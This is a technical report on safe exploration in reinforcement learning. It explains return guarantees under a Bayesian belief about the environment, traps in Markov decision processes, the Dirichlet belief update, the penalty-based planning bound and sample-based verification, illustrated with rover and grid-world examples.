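# Return guarantees under a Bayesian belief and in the true environment

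## Markov decision processes, traps and beliefs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions, observing what follows and adjusting. Safe exploration deals with actions the agent cannot undo. A helicopter learning to fly can crash, and a rover mapping a crater can drive down a slope it is unable to climb. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposes that the agent explore only in ways that leave it able to return to a safe home state with some required probability. The agent does not know its environment, so it computes this probability from its belief about what the environment might be like. A rover can therefore meet a 98 per cent requirement under its belief even when the actual terrain offers no way home.

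### States, actions and policies

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For each pair (s, a), these probabilities sum to one. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An MDP also has rewards, which affect what the agent wants to explore but hardly affect whether it can come back. Kearns and Singh assume that the agent can always observe which state it is in.

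Moldovan and Abbeel use a terrain that makes a good small example. The map is a grid of squares, each with a height from 1 to 5. A move to a neighbouring square succeeds if that square is at most one level higher than the present one; otherwise the rover stays where it is. It can therefore go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. (For a simulated Mars rover they set the same asymmetry in degrees, allowing moves on slopes between −45 and +5.)

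A small example uses three squares from such a map: home at height 3, a crater floor at height 1, and a ledge that touches both. These are the states, and the actions are to drive towards another square or stay put. Driving from home to the crater floor succeeds with probability 1, but driving straight back succeeds with probability 0.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form, it assigns one action to each state. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) also allows randomised policies, which assign each state a probability for every action. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) lets the choice depend on the whole history so far. An explorer needs a history-dependent policy because what it has seen should affect what it does. The policy, environment and starting state together determine the probability of any later event,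 including the rover reaching home.

### Reachability, traps and ergodicity

A state B is reachable from a state A if some policy started in A visits B at least once with probability one. Whether home is reachable from the crater floor depends on the ledge's height. If the height is 2, the rover can climb one level onto the ledge and one more to home. If it is 3, 4 or 5, the rover cannot get onto the ledge. If it is 1, the rover can drive onto the ledge but no further.

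A trap is a state or set of states from which no policy leads back to the home state. The floor alone is a trap if the ledge has height 3 or more, and the floor and ledge together are a trap if the ledge has height 1.

Some papers, including *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022), require only a positive probability of arrival. For a single journey, this is weaker than requiring arrival with probability one. If the only road home crosses a slope that destroys one rover in a hundred, the rover can get home but is not certain to. The two requirements are equivalent in a finite environment where every state can be reached from every other with positive probability, because a failed attempt always leaves the agent in a state from which it can try again, and repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability one.

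Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other. Boone calls this property "communicating" and reserves "ergodic" for a much stricter one, that the agent keeps revisiting every state whatever policy it follows. The three squares with a ledge of height 2 are communicating but not ergodic in Boone's sense, because a rover that stays at home never reaches the floor. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses ergodic reward processes, in which the average along one endless run equals the average across many runs. Work on return guarantees uses Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, and so does the rest of this report.

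The diameter of an environment is the largest average number of steps needed to get from any one state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves an upper bound on how much reward its learner loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. This bound grows with the diameter. A single trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee in environments with traps.

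### Why ordinary explorers assume that there are no traps

The assumption has a reason behind it. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that an agent without prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is good in some state until it has tried the alternatives there and compared them. To do this it must return to the state many times, which is possible only if the alternatives don't prevent it from returning. Their algorithm, R-max, starts from a model in which every untried action earns the largest possible reward. It plans as if the model were true, so the agent heads for whatever it does not know, and it replaces the optimistic guesses with observed frequencies once it has enough observations. This works very well in an ergodic environment, because the agent either collects nearly the best reward or learns something.

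Suppose the same algorithm controls the rover at home. The rover has never driven to the crater floor, so the algorithm's model assigns the maximum reward there, and the rover drives down. If it drops off a ledge it can't climb back up, it can't explore any further. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, an explorer of this type stranded itself on its third move.

The optimality theorems can still hold after an agent falls into a trap. Kearns and Singh note that without their assumption one can still ask for a policy that is nearly optimal from the state in which the agent ends up. A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater meets that standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, make the same observation about agents that become optimal in the long run: a trapped agent is acting optimally because the best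 available policy does as badly as any other. They also prove that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, provided that the true environment never offers endless near-maximal reward. This is because an agent that explores enough to be sure of the best policy tries everything, including fatal actions.

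Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, call the assumption "rarely verified in practice". They are mainly concerned not with traps but with states that the designer lists and the agent can never reach, which an optimistic explorer keeps trying to visit. Their algorithm handles these unreachable states, but it still requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, that is, that there are no traps.

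Newer methods built for autonomy still get trapped. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) compares methods that learn without resets, some of which learn a separate recovery policy and some of which learn under safety constraints. As the environment became less reversible, all of them ended up in the trap, while learners that received resets kept learning. The recovery policies worked for small deviations but failed where the pull of the trap exceeded the force of the actuators. More training cannot help there because no recovery policy exists.

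One way to deal with traps is to give the agent a mentor who knows the environment better. Cohen and colleagues let a mentor explore for the agent, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm that asks for help and still earns high reward without resets. Without a mentor, an agent can rely only on its belief to judge where the traps might be.

### Beliefs and how data change them

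A belief is a probability distribution over possible environments. The agent starts with a prior and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior as data come in. With a finite list of candidate environments, the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the latest observation under that candidate, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies this update to a list of learned models, all equally probable at first.

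Suppose the prior gives each of the ledge's five possible heights probability 1/5. Only height 2 provides a way back from the crater floor, so the probability of a way back is also 1/5. If an image from orbit rules out heights 4 and 5 and fits the other three equally well, each of those three rises to 1/3, and so does the probability of a way back. A candidate that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the image shows, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior probabilities. The model class is the set of environments to which the prior gives some probability, and the belief can never include any others. Even *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), which maintains a belief over infinitely many MDPs, fixes the possible states, actions and rewards in advance.

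When the transition probabilities themselves are unknown, the candidates form a continuum, and the usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution. It is a distribution over lists of probabilities p₁, …, pₖ that sum to one, with a positive parameter αᵢ for each outcome and a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × … × pₖ^(αₖ−1).

Each parameter αᵢ behaves like a count of outcome i. If the agent takes the action and outcome i follows, the likelihood gains a factor of pᵢ, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with αᵢ increased by one. The mean probability of outcome i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) uses one such distribution for each state-action pair and mentions that a common default prior sets every parameter to 1, which makes all lists of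 probabilities equally likely.

Suppose the rover tries to cross a stretch of the crater's rim. It may get across, spin its wheels and stay where it is, or slide to the floor, which in this case is known to be a trap. It makes ten attempts, driving back by a safe road after each success. Eight attempts succeed and two end with spinning wheels.

| Outcome | Prior parameter | Observed | Posterior parameter | Mean before | Mean after |
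|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Stays put | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Slides into the crater | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

With only two outcomes, sliding and not sliding, the Dirichlet distribution becomes a Beta distribution, here with parameters 1 and 12. Its mean is 1/13, or about 0.08, but under this belief there is still a probability of 0.8¹², about 7 per cent, that the chance of sliding is above 0.2.

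The 0.08 depends a good deal on the prior, because the rover has never seen a slide. A slide would have ended its data collection. Until a fatal transition happens, the only data on it are the times it could have happened but did not.

Counting has two further drawbacks when the question is whether the rover can return. With an independent Dirichlet distribution for every state and action, crossing one stretch ten times doesn't change the belief about the next stretch, and the rover can learn that a move leads off a cliff only by making that move. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the unknowns be correlated, and say that such correlations are usually necessary for safe exploration. In their terrain, the unknowns are the heights of the squares. The rover sees the heights of neighbouring squares before entering them, and from one observed height it can determine the outcome of every move into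 that square from a square whose height it knows.

The other, less visible drawback is that a prior with a positive parameter for every possible next state gives probability zero to any transition being impossible, and therefore to any trap existing. Under such a belief, a rover that moves at random eventually gets home from anywhere with probability one, and every policy counts as safe, as Moldovan and Abbeel remark of any belief that gives ergodicity probability one. The default prior with all parameters equal to 1 has this drawback when it covers every state. A designer who wants the belief to include traps has to add them, either by declaring some transitions impossible or through a hidden quantity such as height.

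### Chance and uncertainty about the environment

The rim and the ledge expose the rover to different kinds of uncertainty. Whether the next crossing of the rim ends in the crater is a matter of chance, and even someone who knew the exact probability of a slide could not say whether one will happen. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The ledge's height is already fixed, but whether it is 2 is unknown. This uncertainty is called epistemic, because a good enough camera would resolve it.

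Baumann and colleagues give an example in which the risk to a robot can be treated as known or as uncertain. A delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys it, or a longer, safe route. The short route earns more on an average single trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it is almost sure to be destroyed eventually. They then consider deploying the robot in either a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk per trip on the short route is zero in the town and 2 per cent in the city, and that the robot thinks the two equally likely. Its risk on the first trip is still 1 per cent. Over a hundred such trips, however, it survives with probability 0.37 if the risk is known to be 1 per cent, and 0.57 under the town-or-city belief, which is the average of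 certain survival in the town and a 13 per cent chance in the city.

The return guarantee combines the two kinds of uncertainty into one number. If the belief gives environment i probability b(i), and the chosen policies get home in that environment with probability q(i), the probability of return is the sum of b(i) × q(i) over all environments. Moldovan and Abbeel write this as a nested expectation, with the inner average over chance and the outer average over the belief.

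In one of their deterministic grid worlds, moving east leaves a 0.8 probability of return because one unseen square has five equally likely heights, one of which blocks the way back. So q is 1 in four of the environments and 0 in the fifth. Crossing a rim with a known slide probability of 0.2 also leaves a 0.8 probability of return. But if ten rovers cross the rim, two are lost on average, whereas if ten move east, either all of them can return or none can.

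## Stating the return guarantee

Driving east gives the rover a 0.8 probability of return, so whether it may do so depends on the probability the designer requires. But a return probability is defined only once the designer has specified which policy would bring the agent home, what information that policy may use, and when the agent is told to return.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

Moldovan and Abbeel count an outbound policy πₒ, the rule the agent follows while exploring, as safe if

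there exists a πᵣ such that Eᵦ { E(P, s₀, πₒ) [ E(P, S(T), πᵣ) [ B ] ] } ≥ 1 − delta.

Here delta is the allowed probability of failing to return, so a 98 per cent requirement means a delta of 0.02. Moldovan and Abbeel use the same letter for the required probability of success, so the same requirement would be a delta of 0.98 in their notation. E(P, s, π) is the average over runs that start in state s and follow policy π in an environment with transition probabilities P.

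The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. B equals 1 if the agent reaches the home state s₀ at least once after the call to return, and 0 if it never does, so its average is the probability of returning. The innermost average is over the trip back, when the agent follows the return policy πᵣ from the state S(T) it has reached at the recall time T. The middle average is over the trip out, which starts at home and follows πₒ, and over T if T is random. Together these two averages give q, the return probability in one environment. Eᵦ then averages q over the belief β. This belief-relative guarantee bounds the failure probability averaged over the environments the agent considers possible, but does not by itself bound the failure probability in the environment the agent is in.

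In the three-square example, the ledge offers a way up from the crater floor with probability 1/5. Suppose the rover drives to the floor on its first move and waits there, with a 1 per cent chance that the call comes before it has moved. If the call comes that early, the rover is already at home, which counts as a return. The return probability is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208.

The same P appears in both inner averages because the rover has to come back through the environment it went out through. For example, suppose a strip of sand is firm or soft with probability 1/2 each, and soft sand stops the rover at the near edge. If the sand is firm, the rover can cross in both directions, and if it is soft, the rover never leaves its starting side, so the return probability is 1. Drawing a new environment for the trip home would give 0.75, because the sand could then turn soft while the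 rover was on the far side.

In the guarantee, "there exists" comes before all the averages, so the planner may choose πᵣ based on the belief and the outbound policy, but must do so without knowing P. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is tractable.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Labeling individual states and actions as safe or unsafe cannot capture the return guarantee, because the chance of returning depends on the whole policy. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, the first action out of the start state leaves the agent unable to return with probability 0.2. One policy takes that action once and then alternates between harmless moves, so it returns with probability 0.8. Another policy starts with the same action but then keeps repeating one that has a 0.1 chance of ending in a sink, so it eventually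 ends there with probability one. The two policies share the first action and the state it leads to, so neither label fits that action or state.

Forbidding the repeated action works in their example but not when the danger lies in the number of visits, which is their more general point. If each crossing of a rim carries a 2 per cent chance of a fatal slide, one trip out and back succeeds with probability 0.98², about 0.96, and twenty-five such trips succeed with probability 0.98⁵⁰, about 0.36. A list of forbidden actions must either allow all fifty crossings or rule out even a single trip.

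Lists are still useful for systems simple enough that an expert can write them, as Moldovan and Abbeel suggest in a 2011 workshop version of the work. For example, experienced pilots can specify the attitudes, positions and speeds from which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down.

The next candidate definition moves "there exists" inside the average over the belief. It requires only that, with enough probability, the environment has some return policy that works. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample with two equally likely environments. In both, the agent can go from the start to a state B, but the way back runs through a state U in one and a state L in the other. Each environment has a return policy, so the weaker definition gives a return probability of 1. But the agent at B doesn't know which way to go, and it can't recover from a wrong choice. Under Moldovan and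 Abbeel's own definition, the return probability is 0.5 whichever way the agent picks.

This order of "there exists" and "for all" also separates two families of methods in other work. In *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) contrast techniques that compute a separate policy for each environment in a family with their own, which seeks a single policy that reaches the target in all of them. An agent that can't look up which environment it is in can use only the single policy.

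The last candidate replaces the belief with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities. Suppose a slope out of the crater is either always climbable or never climbable, with probability 1/2 each. In the average MDP, attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.5, so the rover gets out within ten attempts with probability 0.999. Under the belief, the probability stays at 0.5 however often the rover tries, because its attempts either all succeed or all fail. With only one attempt, both calculations give 0.5, so the error from averaging is easy to miss in a small test.

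Moldovan and Abbeel give a pair of three-state environments with the same defect. The defect also mattered in their Mars simulation, where an explorer held to a 98 per cent requirement on the average MDP did as badly as one with no safety requirement.

### Whether the return policy may learn on the way back

We can add a hill to the earlier example of a fork with two roads home, so that the rover can see from the hill which road is open. A return policy that chooses actions based only on the current square cannot use what the rover saw. It does the same thing at the fork whichever road is open, so the rover gets home with probability 0.5. With a policy that depends on the history, the rover can take the open road and get home with probability 1. Without the hill, memory would not help, because the rover would discover its mistake only at the dead end.

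The formula applies whether πᵣ is a look-up policy or one that learns. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm computes a look-up return policy, which does not account for what the agent might observe later, although the agent updates its belief and replans after every step. Allowing the return policy to learn can never lower the best attainable return probability, because a policy with memory need not use it. A figure computed without learning is therefore conservative. It is dangerous to compute the figure for a return policy that learns and then give the rover one that does not, because the figure may overstate the rover's chance of returning. A guarantee should state which kind of return policy it assumes.

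Learning can greatly increase the probability of success. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with a 52-card deck from which one card is missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as he likes, and must eventually name the missing card. If he guesses at once, he is right with probability 1/52 when every card is equally likely to be missing, but if he keeps looking until he has seen 51 different cards, he is right with probability 1.

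In a variant, the deck has one card too many and the player must name the duplicate. If he names the card he has seen most often, he can bring his success probability as close to one as he likes by sampling longer, but it never reaches one, because the wrong card may have come up most often by luck. A rover that compares two roads by test drives has the same problem if the roads differ only in how often its wheels slip. A delta of zero can therefore rule out every policy even when every positive delta is attainable. Moldovan and Abbeel found a required level of 1 unusable on simulated Martian terrain, because the belief about heights was Gaussian and so always left some probability of a slope that was too steep.

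Learning also requires memory. Van der Vegt and colleagues study an agent that keeps a list of the environments that could have produced its observations. Because the list can only shrink, the problem is easier than general planning with hidden states, but they show that the policy may still need memory exponential in the number of environments.

### Averages and the two-level form

An average return probability of 0.95, like the 0.8 for the rim and for the move east, can come from chance or from uncertainty about the environment. Under belief A, every environment allows return with probability 0.95. Under belief B, 95 per cent of the probability lies on environments where return is certain and 5 per cent on environments where it is impossible. Both beliefs exactly meet a 95 per cent requirement. At the fork, changing only the policy can replace uncertainty about the environment with chance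 while the average stays at 0.5. If the rover always takes the left road, it gets home with probability 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, whereas if it tosses a coin, it gets home with probability 0.5 in both.

The rover doesn't need to toss a coin to maximise its average across the environments, but it may need to if it must meet a requirement in each one separately. For example, only the coin-tossing rover has at least a 0.4 chance of success in both environments. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) proves more generally that a randomised strategy can sometimes do better in every environment than any deterministic one.

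A two-level requirement keeps the environments apart. It has the form

there exists a πᵣ such that Prᵦ [ q ≥ 1 − b ] ≥ 1 − a.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − a over environments, the return probability is at least 1 − b. Here b is a tolerance that the designer sets, not the belief weight b(i) used earlier. This form comes from the percentile criterion in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010). *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) defines the criterion as finding the policy and the largest number y such that the policy's expected reward is at least y with probability at least 1 − a under the belief. If the only reward is 1 for the first arrival at home, the expected reward is the return probability, and y corresponds to 1 − b.

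| Quantity or requirement | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of no loss in 20 trips in the same environment | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Average return probability over the worst 5 per cent of the belief | 0.95 | 0 |
| a = 0.05, b = 0.01 | Fails | Holds |
| a = 0.01, b = 0.05 | Holds | Fails |

The third row of the table uses the measure in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which averages over chance within each environment and is then based on the environments where the policy does worst. A measure that pools chance and uncertainty about the environment would not distinguish A from B. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises one such measure, the average over the worst fraction of all outcomes. This guards against both sources of risk, but for a yes-or-no outcome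 such as getting home, the measure's value is the same under A and B because 5 per cent of all outcomes are failures in both cases.

The average is enough even for a single trip by a single rover, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, which is as meaningful for one trip as for a thousand. *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley thesis, argues that expected reward is the wrong objective when there are no restarts, because the law of large numbers does not apply. This is a good argument about rewards, where one very good outcome can offset several bad ones in the average, but it has less force for whether the rover returns.

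The two-level form is preferable when many trips or many agents depend on the same environment. An operator who can tolerate losing one of twenty rovers, but not all of them, should want a small a and can accept a larger b. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) uses a criterion of this kind in disaster relief to guard against large long-term losses from not knowing the system's true parameters.

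It is also preferable when the designer can still gather information. A good survey would remove all of the risk under belief B, but no survey would remove any of it under belief A. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, pair the criterion with a strategy for using money, time or computation to reduce the uncertainty. Behzadian and colleagues similarly note that someone who finds the guaranteed level too low can collect more data before deploying anything.

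Each form implies a weaker version of the other. A policy that meets the two-level requirement has an average return probability of at least (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.94 for a = 0.05 and b = 0.01. Conversely, if the average failure probability is at most delta, then at most delta/b of the belief can be on environments with a failure probability above b, since otherwise those environments alone would push the average above delta. With delta = 0.01, up to 10 per cent of the belief can therefore be on environments where the agent fails more than one time in ten. To guarantee a = 0.05 at b = 0.1 through the average, the designer would have to set delta to 0.005.

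The two-level form puts no limit on what happens in the remaining share a, so a cautious designer will require both forms. The forms differ only when tolerances are positive. If the list of environments is finite and every tolerance is zero, both forms require return with certainty in each listed environment, and the weights no longer matter.

### Home state, time limit and recall time

The definition guarantees arrival at the home state, but the designer has to choose a good one. With home at height 3, the crater floor is a trap for four of the five ledge heights. If the designer makes the crater floor home instead, every policy on the three squares becomes perfectly safe, because the rover can always drive down. Home should be a place where the agent can stay indefinitely and where someone can recharge, repair or retrieve it. If several places would do, the designer can define B to count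 arrival at any of them, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

Home can also change without the designer intending it. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm sets s₀ to the agent's current state before each round of planning, so each plan concerns the return to the square where the rover made it. For a rover that has to get back to its lander, that return is only one stage of the trip. To keep the lander as home, the outbound average must start from the current state while B continues to count arrivals at the lander.

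B also counts arrivals at any finite time. If a rover can climb out of a crater with probability 0.05 per attempt, it eventually gets out with probability one given unlimited attempts, but with probability 0.64 if its battery lasts for only twenty. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires return within H steps, and they allow several requirements at once, for example 0.99 for eventual return and 0.9 for return before nightfall. H has to be set according to the battery, the weather or whatever else ends the mission.

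The recall time is the easiest of these choices to get wrong. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent is recalled with the same probability 1 − γ at every step, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. The probability that the agent is still exploring at step t is then γᵗ. They set γ to 0.99 in their grid worlds, so the average recall time is 99 steps.

A policy that explores harmlessly for a while and is then certain to enter a trap at step 500 fails only if the call has not come by then, which has probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. Its return probability is therefore about 0.993, which meets a 98 per cent requirement, as does that of any policy whose certain trap lies at step 390 or later. With γ = 0.999, the value in the Mars simulation, the same policy's return probability is only 0.39. But that simulation ran for 15,000 steps, and a certain trap at step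 5,000 would reduce the return probability by only about 0.7 per cent. An agent that replans at every step may notice the trap while it can still turn back, but one that commits to the policy will enter it.

Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe a safe policy as one that the operator could stop "at any time" and still bring the agent home with the required probability. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) likewise credits them with guarantees at every time step. The formula is weaker than these descriptions because it averages over the recall time T, so late failures have little effect on the average when late recalls are rare.

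The method lets a designer who wants the stronger property fix T at the last step of the mission. The policy with the trap at step 500 then scores 0 for any mission longer than that. If the return has no time limit and the return policy may continue the outbound trip before turning back, this requirement also covers every earlier recall, because an agent called back early can continue to the last step and then return as planned.

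That argument fails when there is a time limit, because carrying on uses up the time. The return probability then depends on what triggers the call. Suppose a rover spends 5 per cent of its steps at the far end of its range, where it can get home before its battery dies with probability 0.4, and is certain to get home in time from everywhere else. If the call is equally likely at any step, the return probability is 0.97. If a low battery triggers the call, and the battery runs low at the far end, the return probability is 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition allows T to depend on what has happened so far, so the designer can make T depend on the battery being low.

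## Finding policies that meet the guarantee, and replanning

Checking the exact requirement is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, so Moldovan and Abbeel substitute a stricter requirement that a standard planner can handle. Any pair of outbound and return policies that meets the stricter requirement also meets the original guarantee, though a pair that fails it may still be safe.

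### The average environment with a penalty

Planning is much easier in one environment than across a whole belief. The belief can be replaced by a single environment with its average transition probabilities, but planning in that environment can greatly overstate the chance of return. Moldovan and Abbeel's Theorem 2 corrects for this by adding a penalty for every uncertain move.

Write p(s′ | s, a) for the average of P(s′ | s, a) under the belief β, and r for the average reward. Suppose that the expected total reward lies between 0 and 1 in every environment, whatever the policy and starting state. This holds if the only reward is 1 for the first arrival at home. For any policy π and starting state s,

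Eᵦ { E(P, s, π) [ total of R ] } ≥ E(p, s, π) [ total of r + σ ],

where σ(s, a) is the sum over next states s′ of Eᵦ [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ].

The designer cares about the left side. The right side uses only the average environment, and σ acts as a penalty because it is zero or negative.

The proof shows that the average environment can give the wrong return probability because a transition's probability and the value of the state it leads to can vary together across environments. For example, where a slope is too steep to climb, the rover stays at the bottom, and its chance of returning from there is also lower. The exact correction is the sum over s′ of Eᵦ [ (P − p) × V(s′) ], where V(s′) is the return probability from s′ in the same environment. This correction is awkward to plan with because it depends on the policy. Theorem 2 instead assumes the worst case, in which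 V(s′) is 1 whenever P is below its average p and 0 whenever P is above it.

The theorem statement in Moldovan and Abbeel's conference version has max where it should have min, which turns the penalty into a bonus of the same size. The algorithm listing in that version has the correct sign.

Suppose a move either always works or never works, and the probability under the belief that it works is 0.8. When it doesn't work, the rover stays where it is. The probability of reaching the next square is 1 in environments where the move works and 0 in the others, so it averages 0.8. It falls below that average by 0.8 in a fifth of the belief, which contributes −0.16. The probability of staying put averages 0.2 and falls below that by 0.2 in four fifths of the belief, which contributes another −0.16, so the penalty is −0.32 per attempt. If instead the move had a known 0.8 chance of success on every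 attempt, P would equal p in every environment and the penalty would be zero. The penalty covers only uncertainty about the environment, because the average environment already accounts for chance correctly.

Suppose this move is the last one before home. In the average environment, the rover keeps trying until it succeeds, which takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average. Its total penalty is therefore 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.4 on average, and the bound on its return probability is 0.6, while the true probability under the belief is 0.8. This agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's grid world, where the planner allows the move east, which is safe with probability 0.8, only at required levels of 0.6 or below. They report that the penalty there is twice as large as necessary. The exact correction shows why. The next square leads home in every environment, so the first −0.16 accounts for a risk that does not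 exist.

The bound is looser in other cases. Suppose the way home has ten such moves, each possible with probability 0.98. The rover gets home with probability 0.98¹⁰, about 0.82, if the moves are independent, and with probability 0.98 if a single common cause decides all ten. The bound is 0.6 in both cases because σ depends only on the uncertainty of each move taken separately.

The average environment also has no memory, so a crossing carries the same risk even after the rover has made it safely. Suppose a patch of dust hides a pit with probability 0.02, and a rover that gets across knows it can come back the same way. Its return probability is 0.98. In the average environment, the rover risks the pit again on the way back and the penalty applies in both directions. This gives a bound of about 0.88, so the planner treats a 2 per cent risk as one of nearly 12 per cent.

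In their 2011 workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel also tried the exact correction, recomputing it for each new policy until nothing changed. This worked on some simple problems, but in general the method can keep switching among policies that may be arbitrarily bad, unless the designer limits how much can change in each round.

### Planning the return before the exploration

The algorithm applies the theorem twice, once for the trip back and once for the trip out.

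The planner first finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary planning problem in the average environment. Arriving home gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and each uncertain move on the way subtracts σ. The solution also gives a number v(s) for each state s, which is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from s. A single policy achieves the highest v in every state, so the planner can choose the return policy before it knows where the exploration will lead.

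It then finds the outbound policy that collects the most exploration reward, subject to

E(γp, s₀, πₒ) [ total of (1 − γ) v(Sₜ) + γ σ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ] ≥ 1 − delta.

Here γp is the average environment with a probability 1 − γ of ending at each step, where ending represents the call to return. The first term is the chance that the call comes at step t, multiplied by the bound on getting home from where the rover is then. The second term penalizes uncertain moves on the way out. Moldovan and Abbeel solve this as a linear program whose variables are the expected numbers of times the rover takes each action in each state.

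The solution usually randomises between actions. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following it literally could send the rover on random walks, so their method picks the action with the best safety score among those with positive probability. The rover makes that one move, updates its belief and plans again.

When no policy reaches the required level, the workshop version ignores exploration and maximises safety, which is a sensible default for a rover.

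### Testing policies on sampled environments

A designer can also estimate the return probability directly by fixing the outbound and return policies, repeatedly drawing an environment from the posterior, and computing the pair's return probability q in each one. With both policies fixed, each q can be found by solving a system of linear equations. This method fully accounts for correlations between moves, which the penalty ignores.

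Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, use the results on such a sample to derive a lower bound on the share of the belief that passes a test. If that share is t, then N independent samples all pass with probability tᴺ. So if all N pass, the designer can state with confidence c that t is at least (1 − c)^(1/N). If some fail, a longer formula gives a smaller bound.

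| Samples | Failures | Lower bound on t, 90% confidence | Lower bound on t, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.631 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.388 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.977 | 0.955 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.654 | 0.622 |

The formula for failures is conservative. When the designer fixes both the policy pair and the pass mark in advance, the ordinary binomial bound applies. For two failures in ten at 90 per cent confidence, it gives about 0.55, compared with 0.388 from the formula. The formula also replaces an incorrect one in an earlier conference paper, so older code may need checking.

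The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states or unknowns, although each sample takes longer to check in a larger environment. Badings and colleagues apply the method to a drone model with 900 random parameters. For the return guarantee, suppose an environment passes if its return probability q is at least 0.99. If 459 sampled environments all pass, then with 99 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of the belief's probability is on environments that pass, so the average return probability is at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

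Badings and colleagues assume that the drone's operator observes the day's weather before choosing a strategy, so they allow a different strategy in each environment. For the return guarantee, the designer must instead test the same policy pair in every sample, because choosing the best return policy for each sample would check only that a way home exists.

The test samples must also be new, because policies that a planner chose using one set of samples will do better on that set than on others. Trying many pairs until one passes causes a similar problem. A designer willing to test ten pairs should run each test at 99.9 per cent confidence to keep 99 per cent overall, which raises the number of samples per test from 459 to 688.

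Because the penalty can overstate the risk several times over, a designer who needs 0.98 can run the planner at a lower nominal level and use samples to check whether the resulting pair reaches 0.98. The samples come from the belief, so they can reveal an error in the calculation but not in the belief itself.

### Results in grid worlds and on Mars

The grid-world experiments use random maps of 10 × 10, 20 × 20, 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 squares, with 1,000, 500, 100 and 20 runs respectively. Moldovan and Abbeel vary the danger by turning on average 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the squares into walls. Their explorer earns a bonus for each unseen square that a move would reveal. They run it with and without the safety constraint, compare both versions to the original R-max, and measure how much of the map each uncovers.

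The explorer uncovered more of the map with the constraint, because an explorer without it soon gets stuck. In one map, the safe explorer did not make one move until it had seen enough of the map to find a way back.

The Mars simulation covers 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 squares with 20 m sides, and runs for 15,000 steps. The score is the reduction in entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about the heights the rover has removed.

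| Planner | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint at 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Constraint at 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
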